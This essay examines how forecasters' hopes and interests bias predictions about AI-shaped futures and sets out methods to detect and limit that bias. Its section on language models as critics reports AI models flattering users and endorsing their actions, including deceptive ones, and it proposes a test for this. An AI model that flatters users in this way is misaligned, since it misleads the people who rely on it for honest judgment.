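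In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom described a different distortion, which he called "good-story bias". People's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, so they may overestimate the likelihood of futures that would make a good story. Few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or heroic resistance, but a dull plot is no reason to think an event improbable. The bias may also make a robot uprising seem more plausible than thirty years of arguments over pension rules. It can favour grim futures as well as happy ones, because people can enjoy stories about events they would hate to experience.

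Hanson thinks that distance in time adds its own bias. He relies on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people think about near things concretely and about distant things abstractly, in terms of general goals and principles. Someone might think of a dentist's bill when imagining next Tuesday, but of freedom or justice when imagining 2100. Hanson argues that people therefore idealise distant times, judge them by their basic values, and feel more confident about them than the evidence justifies. He tried to counter this in his book about ems by describing mundane things such as plumbing and office work.

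Krizan and Windschitl (2009) similarly argue in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that people think about an event more concretely and critically as it approaches, which may limit the influence of their wishes. If so, experiments in which people predict a card draw within the hour could understate the bias in forecasts for 2060. However, Hanson applies a theory of everyday judgment to a far longer timescale, and a person who thinks in abstract principles could imagine a tyranny as readily as a utopia.

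### Leaning towards the feared outcome

People sometimes lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl also mention the superstition that predicting success out loud tempts fate.

In one experiment, wanting a result led to both optimism and pessimism. Students earned more if a teammate beat an opponent at trivia. They were too confident that the teammate would win easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too doubtful about hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting the teammate to win may have made them think mostly about what the teammate knew and forget that the opponent would find the same questions easy or hard. Similarly, someone who badly wants democracy to survive AI might study democracy's weaknesses closely and pay little attention to a would-be dictator's problems.

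In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people failed to recognise patterns that threatened them. Fear can also have the opposite effect, so we can't tell which way a forecast leans just by knowing what its author fears. One person who fears mass unemployment may avoid the evidence for it, while another expects the worst.

A forecaster can also believe one number and report another. If missing a disaster would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, officials should take precautions whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%. Suppose an expert puts the chance at 20% but knows that the officials ignore anything below 50%. She may be tempted to say 60%. If the officials then take precautions, her exaggeration has done some good, but 60% is still a bad forecast. An expert who is more afraid of panic or heavy-handed regulation may be tempted to say 5% instead.

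Exaggeration also makes honest warnings less useful. If officials come to expect experts to triple their numbers, they will read an honest 20% as about 7% and do nothing.

### Who gains from a forecast

Some forecasts bring in money, members or influence, whatever the forecasters hope will happen. An AI company can attract investors by predicting that its systems will soon do most jobs. When it talks to regulators, it may gain more by saying that serious harm is far off, or that the danger is real and only careful companies like itself should build the technology. Campaigners for a pause can raise more money if disaster seems close, and campaigners against regulation gain from forecasts that it would slow economic growth. Academics who have spent years predicting that AI would disappoint have reputations to protect, as do those who predicted that it would transform society.

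Funders can bias a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest and no one changes their mind. Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will leave most people poor are spread evenly from 0% to 60%, with an average of 30%. A foundation set up to fight this danger will find the more worried half more convincing. If it pays only that half to publish, the average published estimate will be 45%. A foundation mainly worried about overregulation might fund only the other half, and the average would be 15%.

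A forecaster's stake in an answer isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. Karnofsky had a stake in the outcome of the test of futurists that he funded, but he published their failures along with their successes. However, he decided what counted as a "fine" record, and a critic of his argument might have chosen a stricter standard.

AI companies have some of the strongest interests in these forecasts and some of the best information. Even METR could publish only part of what it learned about the pace of research at Anthropic. Outsiders who distrust the companies' forecasts therefore often have to build their own from figures the companies chose to release.

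## Detecting and limiting the author's preferences

A reviewer who knows an author's hopes and interests still has to check whether these have influenced the predictions. A crude first step is to count how often the predictions match what the author wants.

### Counting agreement

Suppose an author has written a long account of life in 2060. A reviewer lists every yes-or-no question the account answers, such as whether most adults will need a job or whether national elections will continue. A second person, who hasn't read the account, works out from the author's earlier writing which answers the author would prefer. Of the account's 12 answers, 11 match those preferences.

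If each of the 12 predictions had an even chance of matching, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely patterns of matches and misses. One of these patterns has 12 matches, and 12 have exactly 11, so chance alone would produce 11 or more matches 0.3% of the time (13/4,096).

This calculation treats the predictions as independent coin tosses, but predictions about a single society are usually linked. Suppose nine of the 12 follow from one assumption, that cheap AI will be available to everyone. Then either all nine match the author's preferences or none do. The chance of 11 or more matches is now 1/2 (the nine match) times 1/2 (at least two of the other three match), or 25%.

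Some welcome outcomes are also likely. An author who wants fewer children to die of infectious diseases may predict that fewer will, and a long trend supports that prediction. A reviewer who checks 300 unbiased authors should also expect to find about one with a count this high by chance.

A high count is therefore a reason to review the account, not proof of bias. The reviewer should start with the assumption behind the nine linked predictions and ask what supports it. A count of one or zero is just as improbable and should be reviewed too, because the author may be bracing for disappointment or exaggerating a danger. The count can't detect bias in a normative scenario such as *AI 2040*, which includes many events because its writers wanted them to happen.

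### Adjusting a panel's forecast

A panel's answers contain more information than one author's. Each member gives a probability for a statement and rates how much they want it to come true, from −3 to +3. Suppose the statement is that most households will live mainly on a public dividend in 2060. Members who rated it 0 gave it an average probability of 52%, and the average rose by 4 percentage points with each additional rating point. If the panel's overall forecast is 60% and its average rating is +2, subtracting 2 × 4 points gives 52%, the forecast this trend implies for a panel with no preference either way.

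The slope is an estimate. If its plausible range is 1 to 7, the adjusted forecast could be anywhere from 58% to 46%. Subtraction can also give impossible results for small probabilities. A 5% forecast with the same rating would become −3%. One remedy is to subtract in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Going from 60% to 52% lowers the log-odds by about 0.33, and the same reduction takes 5% to 3.7%.

Ecken and colleagues proposed a correction that organisers of Delphi studies can apply after the last round. It identifies which results the panel's wishes may have affected and estimates by how much. Ecken and colleagues intend these estimates to complement the ordinary results, not replace them. That seems wise, because readers can then see both figures and judge the adjustment.

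Organisers can also compare groups without estimating a slope. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 110 experts forecast how COVID-19 would affect European football. The researchers asked the experts about the industry's general prospects, split them into a more optimistic and a more pessimistic half, and found significant differences between the halves' forecasts. This comparison shows which forecasts depend on outlook, but not which half is right.

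If everyone on a panel wants the dividend equally, their answers can't show how probability estimates change with desirability. The organiser then has to estimate that slope from other statements, which can make an unbiased panel look biased. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* re-examines the finding that people think good things are more likely to happen to them than to others. The pattern depended on how rare the events were, not how pleasant. Two of the items with the largest apparent bias were marrying a millionaire and marrying a film star, which participants rated as almost neutral but very rare. Similarly, if a panel's pleasant statements are about likely events such as cheap translation, and its unpleasant ones are about rare events such as the collapse of states, its probabilities will rise with desirability even if nobody is biased.

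The adjustment can also remove real information, because people work towards what they want. *A Revised Framework for the Investigation of Expectation Update Versus Maintenance* describes how people act to change the chances of outcomes they hope for or dread. A panel of legislators who want a dividend may be right to think it likely, since they can vote for it. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts' ratings of desirability correlated at 0.43 with the probabilities they gave for the future. But the correlation was already 0.33 for the present, perhaps because firms had adopted the practices people liked, so much of the link may not have come from hopeful forecasting.

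People also come to like what they expect. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, gave 288 people different information about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if they opposed him. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found that this effect grew once the expected change arrived. San Franciscans, for example, viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect. If a panel first concluded that a dividend was coming and only then began to like the idea, subtracting eight points would distort a forecast that the preference had not influenced.

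An organiser can partly guard against bias by asking panellists what they want before showing them any evidence about what is likely. But stating a preference first may increase the bias, as the experiment with baseball fans suggested. The organiser could ask for preferences and forecasts a few weeks apart, or reverse the order for half the panel and compare the slopes relating forecasts to preferences.

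### Reversing the values

A reviewer can also ask whether the same evidence would convince an author who hoped for the opposite. Suppose an author who favours a dividend cites a two-year trial in which people who received monthly payments kept working. The reviewer imagines a trial of the same size and length in which the recipients stopped working. If the author would then object that two years is too short to show how people behave over a lifetime, the objection also applies to the trial the author cited.

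There is good experimental support for asking people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study that found it deterred murder and another that found it didn't. Each side tended to find the study it agreed with more convincing. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help, but asking them this question largely removed the bias. However, the participants were judging studies that someone else had selected, whereas a forecaster also decides which studies to look for.

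The test examines the argument and doesn't require anyone to guess the author's motives. Readers still guess, and they tend to assume that forecasters want what they predict. In *Social Perception of Forecasters*, Stavrova (2019) told 296 Dutch students about a legal expert who predicted the result of a referendum on a surveillance law. On a nine-point scale, students rated his support for the law at an average of 5.8 if he expected it to take effect and 3.6 if he expected voters to reject it. In a second experiment, 198 people read 28 forecasts on subjects from the weather to a cure for cancer. They made the same assumption, especially on subjects where people's preferences differ, such as elections.

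People judged a forecaster's loyalty by his forecast even when they knew his preference. In the third experiment, 192 people read about Jack, who supports a political party and approves of its programme. They rated him as less loyal to the party and less likely to vote for it if he thought it had a very slim chance of winning.

These guesses have some basis. When Stavrova asked the participants in the second experiment about their own wishes and forecasts, the correlation between the two averaged 0.29. That accounts for only about 8% of the variation (0.29² ≈ 0.08), so a forecast is weak evidence of what a particular forecaster wants. For two outcomes, an end to international terrorism and a rise in income inequality, people who wanted the outcome more thought it less likely, a pattern participants never allowed for when they judged other people.

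A researcher who predicts that a few families will own all the machines may seem to approve of it, and one who predicts that a dividend will fail may seem disloyal to colleagues campaigning for it. Stavrova suggests that forecasters who know this may avoid giving bad news. So readers who guess at forecasters' motives could make forecasts more biased.

### Deciding before the ending is known

The simplest precaution is for the author to write the forecast, with dates and probabilities, and give someone else a copy before writing about whether the outcome would be good. Hanson put the forecast before the evaluation in his book about ems, and the baseball experiment gives this order some support. But the order is a formality for an author who already knows what their evaluation will be, such as someone who has campaigned for a dividend for ten years. Words such as "freed" and "collapse" also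 add evaluation to the forecast itself. An editor can ask for neutral substitutes, such as the number of hours people work.

An author who uses a model can commit to its assumptions before running it by filing a dated document that specifies the model, the range for each uncertain number and which result will count as the main one. The author then reports every later change, with the results before and after. For example, an economist might commit to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 before finding out how much growth the model predicts.

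The best evidence that registering a study in advance limits bias comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but we would expect a drop if researchers had previously chosen the outcome that looked best. Registration is much easier to evade in work on the distant future, because an author can run the model privately first or register something as vague as "a standard growth model".

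Scenario writers can use dice to choose between branches. At each turning point, the writer lists the possible events and gives each a probability before rolling. If the chance of a deal between two powers is 40%, a roll of 1 to 40 on a hundred-sided die means they make one, and the writer has to continue from there. This stops the writer from slightly favouring pleasant events, a bias that can build up over ten turning points. It also stops the writer from always choosing the most likely branch.

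The case for using dice to choose between outcomes rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. The writer's hopes can still influence the odds, and rerolling unwanted results brings the bias back. If a bad ending has a 40% chance and the writer allows two rerolls to avoid it, its chance falls to 0.4³, or 6.4%. Someone else should therefore roll the dice and keep the record. Rolling through the whole tree of outcomes twenty times in outline, before writing one path in full, also helps readers see how unusual the finished story is.

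### Considering the opposite, and training

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's conclusion might be wrong. An author who expects a dividend writes down the best reasons to expect none, checks whether the draft answers them, and revises the probability. In the football study, Beiderbeck and colleagues gave panellists two arguments for and two against each statement, and asked them to add comments on both sides. Winkler and Moser (2016) argue in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* that careful design can reduce both desirability bias and the tendency to follow the majority.

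Arguing against one's own forecast can easily shrink to one weak objection near the end of a chapter. A useful rule is that the author must say how much each objection changed the forecast, even if it made no difference. The author can also overdo it, as Tetlock's experts did when they considered scenarios for Canada's future, and should check afterwards that the probabilities still add up to 100%.

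Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether training improves forecasts. They ran four yearly tournaments in which volunteers forecast events that American intelligence agencies cared about, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour and covered comparison with similar past cases, updating on new evidence, averaging, and common biases. They summarise the improvement in Brier scores as 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. In the first year, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.38, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

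In that first year, a different course taught people to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions, and it worked about as well. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases averaged 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box. However, people probably made such comparisons most often where past cases gave a clear answer.

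The experiment is strong evidence that brief training improves short-range forecasts of politics. It didn't test whether training reduces desirability bias, because the researchers didn't compare forecasts with what each forecaster wanted. Each tournament lasted about nine months, and participants could see their scores. They chose questions from a list instead of writing their own, and an author's preferences may matter most when writing the questions. The researchers also didn't isolate the effect of each part of the course. In their review of earlier work, they conclude that simply teaching people about biases is the least effective method, and that giving them a procedure, such as considering the opposite, works better.

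The gain from probability training may also depend on the scoring rule. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) scored 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament, penalising late errors more heavily because forecasters have better information by then. By that measure, the training may not have improved foresight.

### Critics and adversaries

An author who dreads a society without work may miss objections that someone who longs for it would see immediately. The procedure is to give the draft to a critic with opposed values while its main conclusions can still change, and to print the critic's strongest remaining objection with the author's reply. If nobody suitable will take part, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) suggests creating a proxy, such as a "red team" whose members argue as that person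 would.

*Debiasing with foresight* describes how Erdmann and Kimpeler built measures against bias into a three-year project on digital technology for Germany's environment agency. They interviewed unconventional thinkers, encouraged dissent in workshops, searched for signs of bad developments, and had people reflect on the values behind their views. They consider the project a success. It shows that an agency can use these measures, but there was no comparison project without them, so it doesn't show that they improve forecasts.

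The evidence for debate itself is better, since practice at debating helped groups in the experiment choose the right job candidate. But that problem had a known correct answer. An author can also pick a weak critic, or send the critic only the strongest chapters. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of his book, and the check would have been better still if a third person had picked the pages.

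In an adversarial collaboration, opponents share responsibility for the result. They first agree on exactly what they disagree about, and each gives a probability. They then choose events that will either happen or not by a fixed date, say how each result would change their views, and appoint someone to judge the outcome. They can also bet. If one side gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 20%, the first should be willing to buy, and the second to sell, a 40-cent contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, since each expects to gain 20 cents.

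Argument alone often doesn't bring people's views closer together. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the groups barely converged after extensive debate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more structured approach that the organisers tried in April and May 2023. The 22 participants formed two camps. The concerned camp gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical camp gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the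 gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. The camps were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned camp 40%.

That result is useful even though few minds changed, because it showed that the camps disagreed largely about timing. It reveals little about desirability bias, however. Presumably nobody in either camp wanted a catastrophe, so wishful thinking would have pushed both camps in the same direction, and neither could have detected it in the other. Detecting this bias requires collaborators with different values, such as one who would welcome a world without jobs and one who would hate it.

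Adversaries can also choose questions on which they agree. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade write with people who expect gradual change. They agree that AI will remain mostly an ordinary tool until strong AGI arrives, that it will probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028, and that it will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Both sides could be wrong about these forecasts, but if all of them come true, readers won't have learned which side to believe about the 2030s.

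### Indicators and interests

An author without an adversary can still publish a list of events that would change their mind. Each entry needs a date, a probability and the forecast that would follow. Readers can then check whether the possible revisions average out to the present forecast, as they should. The collaboration on AI risk shows how hard it is to find informative events. It's much easier to name impressive events that almost certainly won't happen, which makes the author look open-minded with little risk of having to revise the forecast. The list is useless if nobody checks it against what happens, so the author should name the person who will do that and publish the results.

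The National Research Council recommends asking which person, group or region would gain or lose most from the technology being forecast, and encouraging participants to disclose traits that might bias them. An author can state their employer, funders, investments and preferred outcome. They should also say how they chose the panel. In slides on how to manipulate a Delphi study, the futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller includes the trick of inviting only experts whose opinions the organizer already knows. Another trick is to combine claims, as in a statement that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because a basic income lets them eat well. Anyone who hopes for better health may then endorse the basic income too.

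Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave higher figures than those who could hide it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A statement that "all authors have biases" is probably worse still, since readers can't tell from it what to discount.

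### Language models as critics

Language models cost little to use as critics and can argue for values that nobody on a team holds, but they tend to agree with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too flattering. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When people described something they had done, the models endorsed it 50% more often than humans did, even when the description mentioned deception. In two experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right. Participants also rated those answers as higher in quality, so an author who chooses the model that seems most helpful may choose the one that agrees most.

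Models also have political leanings. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced this perceived slant. The study measured perceptions of the answers, not their accuracy, and covered current American politics. Still, a question about a citizens' dividend is similar to questions on which the models seemed to lean.

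Newer models may behave differently, but an author can test whichever one they use. They can submit the same draft in two separate conversations, saying in one that they hope for a dividend and in the other that they dread it. If the criticisms differ, the model is adapting to the author. If the criticisms match, the model may still favor one conclusion in both conversations. The author can check for this by reversing the draft's conclusion, keeping evidence of the same quality, and seeing whether the model becomes stricter.

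A model that helps write the forecast needs closer supervision than one that only criticises it, because its leanings can affect which possibilities appear in the draft. Checking the citations, as RAND's researchers did, won't reveal a missing possibility. Since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, an author could use models from several companies and include at least one human critic who would dislike the conclusion.

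### One paragraph, before and after

Here is an invented paragraph by an author who wants a citizens' dividend:

> By 2060 machines will have freed humanity from drudgery. Governments will naturally share the new abundance through a generous dividend, and people will turn to art, family and community. Democracy will flourish, because secure citizens are hard to manipulate. A few wealthy owners may resist, but history shows that they cannot hold back progress for long.

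The forecast makes six predictions: machines do the work, governments share the gains as a dividend, people use their time well, democracy grows stronger, the owners resist, and the resistance fails. The author likes all of them except the resistance. If each prediction had an even chance of matching the author's preferences, five or more of the six would match about 11% of the time. Most of the predictions also depend on the dividend, so they aren't independent, and the count is weak evidence of bias. It is still useful because it leads the reviewer to check the dividend prediction, which the forecast supports only with the word "naturally".

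Reversing the values exposes another gap. A reader who dreads the dividend could argue just as easily that people who depend on a government payment are easy to control, and the author has no evidence that favours one argument over the other. Writing "history shows" does not help either, because the same reader could list reforms that owners defeated.

The author now fixes the condition, that machines can do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people, and replaces "generous" with a comparison to wages. A critic who owns shares in a robot company points out that owners could move their machines abroad. A panel puts the chance that most American households would live mainly on public payments at 60%, with an average desirability of +2. The adjustment described earlier would lower this to 52%. The author settles on 55%, reasoning that people who want a dividend can vote for one. Since that choice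 happens to favour the author's own hopes, the revised paragraph gives all three figures:

> Suppose that by 2060 machines can do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people. There is then about a 55% chance that most American households live mainly on public payments (a panel said 60%, or 52% after adjustment for its preferences), a 30% chance that they live mainly on investments, and a 15% chance that they live mainly on wages. Payments might be well below today's median wage, especially if owners can move their machines abroad. Citizens with secure incomes might take a larger part in politics, or a government might control them by threatening to cut their payments. There is too little evidence to say which is more likely. There is a 20% chance that at least two large countries will tax machines and then repeal the tax by 2040. If that happens, the 55% would fall to 35%, and if it doesn't,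 the 55% would rise to 60%. The author hopes for a dividend and works for a charity that campaigns for one.

The indicator is consistent, since 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 60% = 55%. If the author wants to continue with a story, a colleague rolls a hundred-sided die, with 1 to 55 for public payments, 56 to 85 for investments and 86 to 100 for wages. After a roll of 71, the author would describe a nation of small shareholders, which they might never have chosen to write about.

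The new paragraph is duller, its probabilities are still guesses, and the author still chose to write about household income rather than, for example, war or the treatment of digital minds. But a reader who hates the idea of a dividend could now say which number they dispute and why.

### The case for declared values

Some people who study the future would object to the whole procedure, arguing that values can't be removed from such work and that an author who tries will only hide them. The author still has to decide which futures deserve a chapter, whether to call a job "work" or "drudgery", and when the evidence is good enough to stop looking.

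The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept claims at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 55% has still accepted that figure as correct and had to decide when to stop checking it.

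Another argument is that authors shouldn't remove their values from forecasts. Erdmann and Kimpeler quote a definition of foresight that includes shaping the future as well as exploring it, and nobody can shape the future without preferring some outcomes. A detached tone can also favour present arrangements. For example, a baseline that keeps property law unchanged may look more neutral to people who own property than to people who don't. On this view, authors should state their preferences and argue for them, and readers should seek out authors with different ones.

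This argument is persuasive about the choice of questions. An author who cares about poverty should ask who will be poor, rather than pick questions at random. Rudner is also right that deciding when to stop checking involves values. But it doesn't follow that an author who hopes for a dividend should raise its probability from 52% to 60%. Two people with opposite hopes can agree that the chance is about even and then argue about whether to campaign for the dividend, and both will campaign better with an accurate estimate.

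Declaring one's values is also a weak substitute for limiting their influence, as the experiment with the jar of coins suggests. An author who admits to wanting a dividend and then gives it a 90% chance tells readers which way to correct the figure, but not by how much.
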